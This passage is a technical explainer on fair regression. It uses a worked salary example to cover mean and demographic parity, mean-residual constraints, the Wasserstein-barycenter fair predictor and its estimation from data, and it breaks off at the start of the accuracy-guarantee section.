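# Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters and mean-residual constraints

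## What fairness can mean when the prediction is a number

In statistics and machine learning, fair regression means predicting a quantity, such as a salary, an exam grade or a year of medical costs, while limiting how much the predictions or their errors depend on a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns classification, where a model outputs a yes or a no and one can simply compare how often each group gets a yes. But Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) observe in *Fair Regression* that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a decision, because these limit their autonomy, while tools that supply a score do not have this drawback.

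When predictions are numbers, fairness can mean equalising different things across groups. Two groups can have the same average prediction even though one group's predictions are far more spread out, or the same distribution of predictions even though one group's are mostly too low. The methods fall into two families. One uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while changing the values as little as possible, to give every group the same distribution of predictions. This shared distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. The other family fits a model under constraints on the group averages of either the predictions or the errors.

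### The setting and a running example

Each person has features $X$ (schooling, experience and so on), a sensitive attribute $S$ whose values define the groups, and a target $Y$, the number to predict. A predictor $f$ turns the inputs into a number, and the usual yardstick for it is the expected squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]$. Among all predictors that may use both $X$ and $S$, the regression function has the smallest:

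$$f^*(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,S=s].$$

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, write the target as $Y=f^*(X,S)+\xi$, where $\xi$ is noise that averages zero. The squared error of any other predictor then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f)^2].$$

The noise term does not depend on $f$, so fairness increases the error by the other term, the average squared distance between the fair predictor and $f^*$.

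Chzhen and colleagues use salaries to illustrate the problem. $X$ is a candidate's skills, $Y$ is the current market salary, and $f^*$ reproduces any bias in the market. Suppose that exact expected salaries, in thousands, are uniformly distributed from 30 to 50 in group A, which makes up 40% of people, and from 40 to 80 in group B, the other 60%. The group means are 40 and 60, and the overall mean is $0.4\times 40+0.6\times 60=52$.

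### Why deleting the attribute does not help much

The obvious remedy is to leave $S$ out of the inputs, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. The best predictor that uses $X$ alone is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]=\sum_s \mathbb{P}(S=s\mid X=x)\,f^*(x,s).$$

Without $S$, the prediction is an average of the group-specific predictions, each weighted by the probability that a person with these features belongs to that group. If the features carry no information about group membership, every group has the same distribution of predictions. If the features almost identify the group, nearly all the weight falls on the person's own group, and deleting $S$ barely changes the prediction.

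Real data can be close to the second situation. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining features. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.98 for race in Communities and Crime, a data set on crime rates in US communities, and 0.93 for gender in Adult, which holds US census incomes. It was only 0.69 for race in COMPAS, which records reoffending by defendants in Florida.

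To show the effect of such leakage, the same researchers relabelled every high-earning woman in Adult's training data as a low earner and fitted a logistic regression on the non-sensitive features. On clean test data, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners classified correctly rose from 0.08 to 0.55. The model had learned the false labels' bias against women even though sex was not an input. The equivalent relabelling in COMPAS, where the features are weak predictors of race, left the gap almost unchanged (0.17 before, 0.15 after). These are classification experiments, but the mechanism is the one in the formula above.

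Features that stand in for the attribute are called proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to the attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to it jointly. It also reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. An institution that clears variables for such a list one at a time can easily approve a complex proxy.

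Predictions can depend on the group even when $S$ has no direct effect on the target. Suppose experience raises pay equally for everybody, but one group has less experience on average. Predictions then differ between the groups whether or not $S$ is an input. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) calls the effect of $S$ itself direct bias and the effect of correlated features indirect bias. It divides indirect bias into differences in the features' averages and differences in how the features vary.

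### Three requirements

**Mean parity** fixes one number per group, the average prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}[f]\quad\text{for every group } s.$$

Requiring equal mean predictions across groups addresses the harm of one group being worse off on average, in pay, grades or funding. With two groups, this is equivalent to zero correlation between prediction and group. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) shows that the squared correlation equals the squared gap in means times $\mathrm{Var}(S)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, where $S$ is the group, coded 0 or 1, and $f$ is the prediction. For the salaries this is $400\times 0.24/189.3$, or about 0.51, so group membership accounts for about half the variance of the predictions.

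Mean parity makes the groups' average predictions equal, but their distributions can still differ. If we add 12 to every predicted salary in group A and subtract 8 from every one in group B, both groups average 52, but A's salaries run from 42 to 62 and B's from 32 to 72. A quarter of group B still has a predicted salary above 62, the maximum in group A.

**Demographic parity** fixes the whole distribution, and two functions help to state it. Imagine the members of a group standing in line from the lowest predicted salary to the highest. The cumulative distribution function $F_s(t)$ takes a salary $t$ and returns the fraction of the line at or below it. The quantile function $Q_s(u)$ goes the other way: it takes a position in the line, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and returns the salary found there. In group B a salary of 50 sits a quarter of the way up, so $F_B(50)=0.25$ and $Q_B(0.25)=50$.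 In group A the person a quarter of the way up gets 35. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of $S$, which for two groups means

$$F_A(t)=F_B(t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

or, equally, that the two lines show the same salary at every position. It addresses exclusion at any level of the scale, such as a top pay band that only one group reaches. Agarwal and colleagues point out a practical consequence: if a score satisfies demographic parity, so does every yes/no rule made by cutting the score at some threshold. The shifted salaries above have no such guarantee, since a cut at 62 selects a quarter of group B and none of group A.

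Terminology varies between papers. Yeom and colleagues use "demographic parity" for equal averages, Tierny and colleagues distinguish "weak" and "strong" demographic parity, and Agarwal and colleagues call full independence "statistical parity."

**Equal mean residuals** is a requirement on errors, and so it brings in the observed outcome. A residual is the observed value minus the predicted value, and the requirement is

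$$\mathbb{E}[Y-f\mid S=A]=\mathbb{E}[Y-f\mid S=B].$$

A mean-residual constraint addresses systematic underprediction of one group relative to another. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, study this problem in the formulas that adjust payments to US health insurers for how sick their members are. In their illustration, people with mental health and substance use disorders cost 10,000 dollars a year on average, but the formula predicts 8,000. The insurer is then underpaid by an average of 2,000 dollars per member in this group and has a reason to design its plans so that these people enrol elsewhere. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers do this through their choice of which drugs, services and providers to cover. They argue that equal predictions would be the wrong goal because many underpaid groups really do have higher costs, and forcing the predictions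 together would be unfair to both groups.

Which requirement suits a problem depends largely on how far one trusts $Y$. The two parity requirements don't use $Y$, which makes them attractive when the recorded outcomes carry past discrimination, as market salaries may. Equal mean residuals offers no protection in that case, and Zink and Rose acknowledge that their measures assume an unbiased $Y$. But parity ignores which members of a group get which predictions. Yeom and colleagues imagine a policing model that is biased against one race, and someone who "repairs" it by lowering the scores of randomly chosen people of that race until the groups match. The people of that race whose scores were not lowered are no better off than before.

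*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) defines another criterion, equality of odds, which requires predictions to be independent of $S$ among people with the same true outcome. This is easy to check for a yes/no outcome. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) notes that when the outcome is continuous, each true value may occur only once in the data, which leaves nothing to compare. Agarwal and colleagues also study bounded group loss, which caps the prediction error within each group without requiring the groups' errors to be equal.

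### Measuring the violation

Exact equality is rare in data, so each requirement needs a measure of how far a predictor is from satisfying it. For mean parity, the measure is the gap in means, which is 20 in the running example.

For demographic parity the usual measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions:

$$\mathrm{KS}=\sup_t\,|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|.$$

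In the salary example, the gap is largest at 50. All of group A is at or below 50 but only a quarter of group B is, so the KS distance is 0.75. Published figures aren't all comparable, because Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. With their method, the same salaries give 0.45 for group A and 0.30 for group B.

KS distance counts people and ignores how far apart their predictions are. Two groups whose salaries do not overlap have a KS distance of 1 whether a hundred or a hundred thousand separates them. The Wasserstein-2 distance keeps track of the amounts. In general it is the cheapest way to pair up two distributions when moving a prediction costs the square of the distance; on the real line the cheapest pairing matches people by rank, which gives

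$$W_2^2=\int_0^1\big(Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

Here $Q_A(u)=30+20u$ and $Q_B(u)=40+40u$. The gap grows from 10 at $u=0$ to 30 at $u=1$. Its average square is 433.3, so $W_2$ is about 20.8, in thousands like the salaries. Because the two distributions have the same shape, the 433.3 is the sum of the squared difference in means, $20^2=400$, and the squared difference in standard deviations, 33.3. Tierny and colleagues derive a split of this kind for linear models with normally distributed features.

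The mean residual difference compares errors between groups. It is group A's average residual minus group B's. Zink and Rose use the opposite sign for residuals, predicted minus observed, to match net compensation, a figure health economists already use. Net compensation is the average of predicted minus observed spending in a group, and it is −2,000 dollars in their illustration. The regression function always has a mean residual difference of zero because it is right on average within each group. The difference can be nonzero when a model omits $S$, has the wrong form, or has had its predictions altered to satisfy parity.

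| Measure | Regression function | Means shifted to 52 | 52 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in means | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| KS distance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $W_2$ distance | 20.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Mean residual difference (A minus B) | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The last column shows the trivial solution, a constant prediction. Berk and colleagues note that any constant prediction reduces all their fairness penalties to zero, and it also satisfies demographic parity. But it discards all the model's predictive information, which adds 189.3 to the expected squared error, so a useful method has to reach parity with a much smaller increase. The −20 in the bottom row is harder to avoid, because when average outcomes differ between groups, equal average predictions force unequal average errors.

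### Where to intervene, and what the predictor may see

A fairness method can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. Zink and Rose cite Bergquist and colleagues, who moved funds towards underpaid groups in the raw spending data before fitting a formula. In-processing changes the fit by adding a constraint or a penalty to the squared error. Post-processing changes only the fitted model's outputs. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, favour post-processing because it works on any existing model without retraining, whereas in-processing requires control over training.

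A separate question is whether the predictor may use $S$ when it makes a prediction. An aware predictor, $f(x,s)$, takes the attribute as an input, so it can give different numbers to two people who have identical features but belong to different groups. An unaware predictor, $f(x)$, uses only the features. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, argue that the unaware case matters because the law may forbid direct use of the attribute, or the attribute may be missing when the prediction is due. An unaware predictor can still be trained using the attribute. In what Berk and colleagues call the single-model setting, one linear model is used for everybody and does not take $S$ as an input, but the fitting procedure uses $S$ to compute the fairness penalty.

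### From linear constraints to optimal transport

The methods developed roughly in order of how much of the distribution they control. Berk and colleagues credit Calders and colleagues with starting work on fair regression in 2013, using linear models with equal means or balanced residuals. In 2017 Berk and colleagues proposed a family of convex penalties based on comparisons between people in different groups with similar observed outcomes, which standard solvers handle quickly. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues moved from averages to full independence by dividing the range of predictions into a fine grid and reducing the task to a series of classification problems. In 2020 Chzhen and colleagues and, independently, Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, connected the most accurate predictor under demographic parity to a Wasserstein barycenter, which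 gives an explicit formula when the prediction is a single number. Much of the recent work loosens exact parity. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026), for example, lets the groups' distributions differ as long as every pairwise Wasserstein distance stays below a chosen tolerance.

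## The most accurate predictor with the same distribution in every group

Predicting 52 for everyone satisfies demographic parity, but in the salary example it adds 189.3 to the expected squared error. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues worked out exactly how small the increase can be when the predictor may use the sensitive attribute. Write $\nu_s$ for the distribution of the regression function's predictions in group $s$, and $p_s$ for that group's share of the population. Then

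$$\min_{g\text{ fair}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-g)^2\big]=\min_{\nu}\ \sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu).$$

The left side minimizes over all predictors $g$ that have the same distribution in every group, and the right side minimizes over all distributions $\nu$ on the real line. The search over functions of all the features therefore reduces to a search for one distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter, which minimizes the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the groups' current distributions. In the salary example, the minimum is 104, a little over half the value for the constant prediction.

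The left side leaves out the noise in $Y$, which adds the same amount to every predictor's mean squared error. It does so because the cross term in the squared error, $2\xi(f^*-g)$, averages zero. Once we know a person's features and group, $f^*-g$ is a fixed number and the noise $\xi$ averages zero. Le Gouic and colleagues call this step Pythagoras' theorem, with the noise and the distance to $f^*$ as the perpendicular sides.

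### Why matching by rank is cheapest

Suppose that two people in the same group have predictions $a<b$, and that we must replace these with two new values $c<d$, one each. We can keep the order, so that $a$ becomes $c$ and $b$ becomes $d$, or we can cross it. Crossing costs more, and the difference is

$$\big[(a-d)^2+(b-c)^2\big]-\big[(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2\big]=2(b-a)(d-c)>0.$$

In group A, the lowest and highest predicted salaries are 30 and 50, and the new values to assign to them are 36 and 68. Keeping the order gives a total squared change of $36+324=360$, and reversing it gives $1444+196=1640$. Whenever an assignment gives the higher new value to the person with the lower prediction, swapping the two values reduces the total. The assignment with the smallest total therefore gives the lowest prediction the lowest new value, the median prediction the median new value, and so on. Wang and colleagues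 prove more generally that sorting the new values into the order of the old ones never increases the loss, for squared error and for any other loss with a suitable negative mixed derivative.

### The proof, and the formula that comes out of it

The proof has two parts. First, take any fair predictor $g$ and let $\nu$ be the distribution of its predictions in every group. Each person in group $s$ has an old prediction, drawn from $\nu_s$, and a new one, drawn from $\nu$, so $g$ gives one way of pairing the two distributions. The smallest average squared difference over all pairings is $W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$, so the average squared change in the group is at least that large. Across all groups, the average squared change is therefore at least the weighted sum of these squared distances.

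The other half of the proof constructs a fair predictor that reaches the bound for any distribution $\nu$. A person's rank within their group, $F_s(f^*(x,s))$, is uniform between 0 and 1 in every group, because a tenth of each group falls in that group's bottom tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. If we give each person the quantile of $\nu$ at their rank, predictions have distribution $\nu$ in every group, so the predictor is fair. Because it matches values by rank, its mean squared difference from $f^*$ in each group is exactly $W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$.

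It remains to choose $\nu$. On the real line the squared distance is an integral over ranks, so we can choose the best value at each rank separately. At rank $u$ the groups have the values $Q_s(u)$, and the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them is their weighted mean, $\sum_s p_s Q_s(u)$. Each $Q_s$ rises with $u$, so the mean does too, which makes it a proper quantile function. This gives the fair predictor:

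$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

The formula works from the inside out:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group, $F_s(f^*(x,s))$.
2. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group, including their own.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

With two groups, this is the average of the person's own prediction and the prediction for their counterpart in the other group, each weighted by its group's share. If $f^*$ was already nearly fair, the looked-up values are close to one another and the prediction barely changes. The first step uses $S$, so the rule only works where the predictor may see $S$. An employer also has to estimate $f^*$, the shares and the distributions from data, which the next section covers.

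### The salaries

The quantile functions are $Q_A(u)=30+20u$ and $Q_B(u)=40+40u$. Their weighted average is

$$0.4(30+20u)+0.6(40+40u)=36+32u,$$

so the fair salaries are uniform from 36 to 68 in both groups.

A person in group A with a predicted salary of 40 has rank 0.5, because half of group A is at or below 40. The predicted salary at the same rank in group B is 60. The fair prediction for both people is $0.4\times 40+0.6\times 60=52$. Across all ranks, predictions rise in group A, by 6 at the lowest rank and 18 at the highest, and fall in group B, by 4 at the lowest rank and 12 at the highest.

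The cost follows from the gap between the groups at each rank, $10+20u$, whose average square is 433.3. Members of group A move 60% of the way across the gap and members of group B move 40% of the way:

$$0.4\times 0.6^2\times 433.3+0.6\times 0.4^2\times 433.3=62.4+41.6=104.$$

Group A is smaller but accounts for more of the added error because its predictions move further. For any two groups, the sum simplifies to $p_Ap_BW_2^2(\nu_A,\nu_B)$. Here the squared distance is 400 from the difference in means plus 33.3 from the difference in spread, so 96 of the 104 in added error comes from equalizing the averages and 8 from equalizing the rest of the distributions. That split is specific to this example. If two groups had the same average but very different spreads, all of the added error would come from equalizing the rest of the distributions.

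Other shared distributions also satisfy demographic parity, at a higher price. Any alternative costs 104 plus its own squared Wasserstein distance from the barycenter.

| Distribution given to both groups | Range | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Barycenter | 36–68 | 104 |
| All current predictions pooled | 30–80 | 128 |
| Group B's current distribution | 40–80 | 173.3 |
| 52 for everyone | 52 | 189.3 |
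| Group A's current distribution | 30–50 | 260 |

The barycenter averages the two groups' salaries at each rank, whereas the pooled distribution mixes the groups' members. Pooling leaves the overall distribution of salaries unchanged, but because it keeps the full range from 30 to 80, the top salary in group A rises from 50 to 80.

In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) use the right side of the theorem to define the unfairness of any predictor as the weighted sum of squared distances from its group distributions to their barycenter. The increase in mean squared error from exact parity then equals the unfairness of $f^*$, and both are measured in squared thousands here. If every salary doubled, both would quadruple, while the KS distance would stay at 0.75. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026)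 uses the same identity as its starting point for fairness constraints based on causality.

### A lower bound for other kinds of fairness

The first half of the proof compares old and new predictions one group at a time, and it never needs the new distributions to be equal. Le Gouic and colleagues use this to prove a more general bound. For any set $\mathcal{G}$ of permitted predictors, the smallest possible increase in squared error is at least

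$$\inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \sum_s p_s\,W_2^2\big(\nu_s,\nu_s(g)\big),$$

where $\nu_s(g)$ is the distribution of $g$'s predictions in group $s$. If $\mathcal{G}$ holds only linear models, or only predictors that do not take $S$ as an input, the bound is still valid. No unaware predictor that satisfies demographic parity for the salaries can cost less than 104.

To show that a predictor in $\mathcal{G}$ can reach the bound, the second half of the proof replaces a predictor with a rank-matched version that has the same distribution in every group. This version must also belong to $\mathcal{G}$. Le Gouic and colleagues call the list of a predictor's group distributions its fairness profile, and they call a set of predictors profile complete if it contains every predictor that shares a profile with one of its members. For such sets the bound is exact, provided that each $\nu_s$ has a density.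 The set of linear models is not profile complete because the rank-matched version of a linear model is usually not linear, and the set of unaware predictors is not because rank matching uses $S$.

Demographic parity qualifies because it depends only on the profile. A limit on the variance of the groups' average predictions, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g\mid S])\le\alpha$, also qualifies. With $\alpha=0$ this is mean parity. For the salaries, the bound is then the 96 computed above, and shifting each group to a mean of 52 achieves it. For yes/no predictions, a cap on the ratio between the groups' rates of "yes" qualifies as well.

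Equal mean residuals also passes, even though it involves $Y$, because a group's average residual is its average outcome minus its average prediction, and no predictor can change the average outcome. The bound is zero here because $f^*$ already meets the requirement. Equality of odds does not pass, because two predictors can have the same distribution in each group and still relate differently to the true outcomes.

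Le Gouic and colleagues constructed the best predictor only for demographic parity, and left open how to construct it for profile-complete sets in general.

### When many people share a prediction

Chzhen and colleagues assume that the predictions in each group have a density. Chzhen and Schreuder make a slightly weaker assumption, that no single value has positive probability and the variances are finite. Both assumptions rule out large numbers of people sharing exactly the same prediction, which often happens with real models. A decision tree assigns one value to everybody in a leaf, and a points system has a limited number of possible totals.

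Suppose that all members of group A have identical features and a predicted salary of exactly 40, while group B is still uniform from 40 to 80. A rule that gives equal inputs equal outputs must predict one number for all of group A. Demographic parity then requires the same number for all of group B. The best choice is 52, which gives a mean squared difference of 176 from the original predictions. The right side of the theorem is 128, so the equality fails.

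Le Gouic and colleagues make the two distributions equal again with a random draw. Each member of group A receives a random rank $u$ between 0 and 1 and then the corresponding average, $0.4\times 40+0.6\,(40+40u)=40+24u$. Both groups are now uniform from 40 to 64, and the average squared change in the predictions is 128. However, two people in group A with the same features can receive salaries that differ by as much as 24,000 solely because of the draw. When features vary among people with tied predictions, an employer could instead break the ties by a feature such as years of experience, which at least gives a reason for the difference. Chzhen and colleagues break ties in their estimator by adding a very small amount of random noise to each prediction. With large blocks of ties, this has the same effect as the draw.

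### Order within groups, weights and the wage bill

The rule never reverses the order of two people in the same group. If one member of group A had a higher predicted salary than another before the correction, they still do after it, because both the rank and the averaged quantile function rise with the original prediction. Chzhen and Schreuder consider this property particularly attractive, and note that other researchers call it "rational ordering" in work on classification. It rules out the crude repair in Yeom and colleagues' policing example, which lowered the scores of randomly chosen people. But if the market underpays some members of group A relative to others in the group, the fair predictor keeps them in the same wrong order.

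What happens to the total wage bill? Chzhen and colleagues calculate it for one matched pair: a person $x$ in group 1 and a person $\bar x$ at the same rank in group 2, where group 2 is the larger. Before the correction the two together cost $f^*(x,1)+f^*(\bar x,2)$. Afterwards each receives $p_1f^*(x,1)+p_2f^*(\bar x,2)$, so the pair costs twice that. The difference is

$$\Delta=(p_2-p_1)\big(f^*(\bar x,2)-f^*(x,1)\big).$$

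(The last term in the published formula is $f^*(\bar x,1)$, which is a slip.) For the people at 40 and 60, the wage bill goes from 100 to 104, and $\Delta=0.2\times 20=4$. Chzhen and colleagues describe this as the potential extra money that fairness requires. The company's total wage bill does not change, however, because the population does not divide into such pairs. Among 100 people, the 40 in group A gain 12 on average and the 60 in group B lose 8 on average, so the gains and losses are both 480.

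Chzhen and Schreuder prove this in general. The mean of the shared distribution is the weighted average of the group means, so it equals the old overall mean when the weights are the group shares. They also allow other weights, which express a different view of whose predictions should move. With group shares as weights, a minority that makes up 5% of the population moves 95% of the way towards the majority, which raises the minority's salaries if they were lower and cuts them if they were higher. Weights inversely proportional to the shares mostly move the majority towards the minority, and equal weights move each group halfway.

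In the salary example, equal weights give a shared range of 35 to 65, and inverse weights give 34 to 62. Equal weights lower the average salary from 52 to 50, and inverse weights lower it to 48. The added squared error over the actual population is 108.3 with equal weights and 121.3 with inverse weights. An employer who chose equal weights because they sound more even-handed would cut the wage bill by about 4% and lose some accuracy.

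### Whether equal rank means equal desert

Under the rule, people who hold the same rank within their respective groups receive the same salary. Chzhen and colleagues describe this as a philosophy that such people should be paid equally, but that claim depends on an assumption about the groups.

One sufficient premise is that merit, $m$, is uniform from 0 to 1 in both groups, and that the market pays $30+20m$ in group A and $40+40m$ in group B. Within each group, a person's rank by salary is then also their rank by merit, and the fair predictor gives everyone a salary of $36+32m$. Equal merit gets equal pay, and the correction has removed exactly the market's bias. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, find a similar assumption behind statistical parity in general, that talent and motivation have the same distribution in every group.

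The economist John Roemer defends comparing people by their rank within their group, even when merit differs between groups in absolute terms. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, explain his view with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so on Roemer's view they have made equal efforts and should have equal prospects. Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice, though they have the same education. Roemer argues that the distribution of effort within a group is part of the group's circumstances, for which no individual member is responsible, and that comparing ranks removes its influence. The fair predictor can also give different results to two people who both start at 50. The one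 in group A ranks at the top of the group and moves to 68, while the one in group B is a quarter of the way up and moves to 44. Whether such a difference is acceptable, or even legal, comes up again with unaware predictors.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) offers a more practical argument. It links people from groups that are hard to compare directly if they are in the same quantile of their own groups, on the grounds that rankings within a group are less affected by bias between groups. This is plausible if the bias affects everyone in a group equally, but less so if it mainly affects some members, such as mothers among women.

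The objection is that equal ranks can mean different things in different groups. In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins compares two students at the same low percentile, one at a school in a poor area with few jobs and the other at a top private school. Roemer's method would count their efforts as equal. Jenkins argues that people who face such different possibilities are probably doing different things when they try hard or fail to, and he doubts that chance and choice can be separated even within a group. Arif Khan and colleagues call this the apples and oranges problem, because ranking the apples and ranking the oranges does not show how to choose between the best apple and the best orange.

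The difficulty is greater for salaries than for effort, because $f^*$ ranks people by what the market pays them. Suppose again that experience raises pay equally for everybody, but group A has less of it on average. Rank matching then assigns the same pay to a person with the median experience in group A and a person with the median experience in group B, who has more. This is defensible if discrimination kept group A from gaining experience, but much harder to defend if group A is simply younger. The formula is the same in both cases, and you can't tell from the distribution of predictions which one applies.

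The US Employment Service once used a version of this rule. It converted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery, a test for job seekers, into percentiles within three groups: black, Hispanic and other. The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* dates the system to 1981 and reports that about 18 million people a year took the service's tests. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both appear to an employer as a 70, with no mention of their groups. The National Academies committee worried that employers would assume the two had equal raw scores and, worse, equal expected performance on the job. The fair predictor is easy to misread in the same way, because a fair salary of 52 corresponds to an expected market salary of 40 in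 group A and 60 in group B.

The committee nevertheless recommended keeping some form of score adjustment. It argued that the burden of an imprecise test should not fall mostly on people who already suffer the effects of discrimination, rather than that the groups were equally deserving. The test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3, and its errors harmed the lower-scoring group more. In a study of 136 carpenters, half of the black carpenters who did good work would have failed at the cutoff the committee used for illustration, compared with 15% of the white carpenters who did good work. But in the same table, half of the white carpenters who failed did good work, compared with only a quarter of the black carpenters who failed, so the test did not underestimate black carpenters in the ordinary statistical sense. Congress rejected the committee's position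 and banned adjusting employment test scores by race in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

The barycenter theorem does not support either side of this dispute. Its proof matches ranks because of the swap argument, which concerns squared distances and not what people deserve. Demographic parity alone does not require preserving the order within a group. We could give the fair salaries to group A in reverse, with 68 for the person who started at 30 and 36 for the person who started at 50, and both groups would still be uniform from 36 to 68. The mean squared distance from $f^*$ would rise from 104 to 189.3, the same as predicting 52 for everyone. We keep the original order because it is more accurate, but accuracy here means closeness to $f^*$, the market salaries whose bias was the reason for wanting parity.

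This reply answers the objection to the theorem, but the objection then applies to parity itself. Suppose an employer wants the same distribution of salaries in both groups and wants to keep the order within each group. Then the people at the medians of groups A and B must both receive the median of the shared distribution. The same holds at every other rank, for any loss function and any shared distribution. Anyone who thinks ranks are not comparable across groups must give up either exact parity or the order within a group.

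## Estimating the corrected predictor from data

To compute the fair predictor from a sample, Chzhen and colleagues replace each unknown quantity in its formula with an estimate. The procedure can be written in a few lines of code.

### The algorithm

The procedure uses two data sets. The labelled data record each person's features, group and outcome. The unlabelled data record only features and group.

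1. Fit any regression model $\hat f$ to the labelled data.
2. Split each group's unlabelled people into two halves.
3. Predict a value for each of them with $\hat f$, and add a tiny random number, uniform between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, to break ties. Chzhen and colleagues suggest $\sigma=0.00001$.
4. Sort the predictions in each half. One half becomes the group's rank list and the other its lookup list.
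5. For a new person, compute $\hat f(x,s)$, add the same kind of noise, and find what fraction of their own group's rank list lies at or below the result.
6. Read the value at that fraction in every group's lookup list, and average these values using the observed group shares as weights.

Suppose the unlabelled sample in the salary example has 400 members of group A and 600 of group B, so each half of A's sample has 200 people and each half of B's has 300. A new member of group A has a predicted salary of 40, the group's true median. By chance, 104 of the 200 people in A's rank list are at or below 40, so the estimated rank is 0.52 instead of 0.5. The algorithm reads the 104th value in A's lookup list and the 156th in B's. If those are 40.4 and 60.8, the fair salary is $0.4\times 40.4+0.6\times 60.8=52.64$, compared with the exact value of 52.

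Sorting takes time of order $N_s\log N_s$ for a group with $N_s$ unlabelled people and happens only once. Each new prediction then needs one search in a sorted list, which takes about 20 comparisons for a list of a million entries.

Only step 1 uses outcomes, because a rank compares a prediction with other predictions, and predictions depend only on features and group. This is useful when outcomes are scarce. For example, an employer might know the market salaries of a few hundred people but have the CVs of many thousands.

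However, the unlabelled sample should not include people whose data trained the model. A flexible model fits its training outcomes too closely, so its predictions for those people are distributed differently from its predictions for newcomers, which makes the newcomers' ranks wrong. An employer with no separate unlabelled data can set aside part of the labelled sample and ignore its outcomes.

### How close the result is to parity

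Let $N$ be the number of unlabelled people in the smaller of two groups. Chzhen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_t\big|\mathbb{P}(\hat g\le t\mid A,\text{data})-\mathbb{P}(\hat g\le t\mid B,\text{data})\big|\Big]\le\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

The quantity in square brackets is the KS distance for the predictor $\hat g$ estimated from one data set, and the expectation averages it over the data sets we might have drawn. The bound is about 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000. It holds for any distribution of the data and any base model, including a useless one, so it does not guarantee accuracy. With more than two groups, it applies to each pair.

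The proof relies on the tie-breaking noise, which ensures that no two predictions coincide, so a person's exact rank within their group is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the model. The only error comes from estimating that rank with a list of $n=N/2$ people. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on empirical distributions, bounds the expected largest error by $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$ for any distribution.

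The constant 6 is the same in the latest preprint and the conference version, but the steps of the printed proof add up to about $7.1/\sqrt N$. One step unnecessarily doubles each group's error. Without the doubling, the total is about $3.5/\sqrt N$, so the stated bound is correct. Typical violations are smaller still. For two large groups of equal size, the average KS distance is about $1.7/\sqrt N$, which is 0.055 at 1,000 people and 0.017 at 10,000.

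Chzhen and colleagues also prove a bound that looks far stronger:

$$\sup_t\big|\mathbb{P}(\hat g\le t\mid A)-\mathbb{P}(\hat g\le t\mid B)\big|\le\frac{2}{N+2},$$

and the left side is exactly zero if the groups have equally many unlabelled people. At 1,000 people the bound is 0.002. The difference is that these probabilities average over data sets before comparing the groups. A newcomer is equally likely to land in any position among $n$ earlier members of their group, so with equal group sizes the ranks have the same distribution in both groups. (This argument also needs the ranks to be independent of the lookup lists, which is why the algorithm splits the sample.) In one data set, group A's rank list may happen to contain too many high earners, which pushes the ranks of all later members of group A down. In another data set the opposite happens, and the averaging cancels the two.

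With four unlabelled people in each group, the violation averaged over samples is exactly zero, but the KS distance of a predictor fitted to a single sample is 0.27 on average. An employer fits the correction once and applies it to everyone, so the relevant bound is $6/\sqrt{N+1}$.

### How close it is to the best fair predictor

The accuracy guarantee compares $\hat g$ with the exact fair predictor $g^*$:

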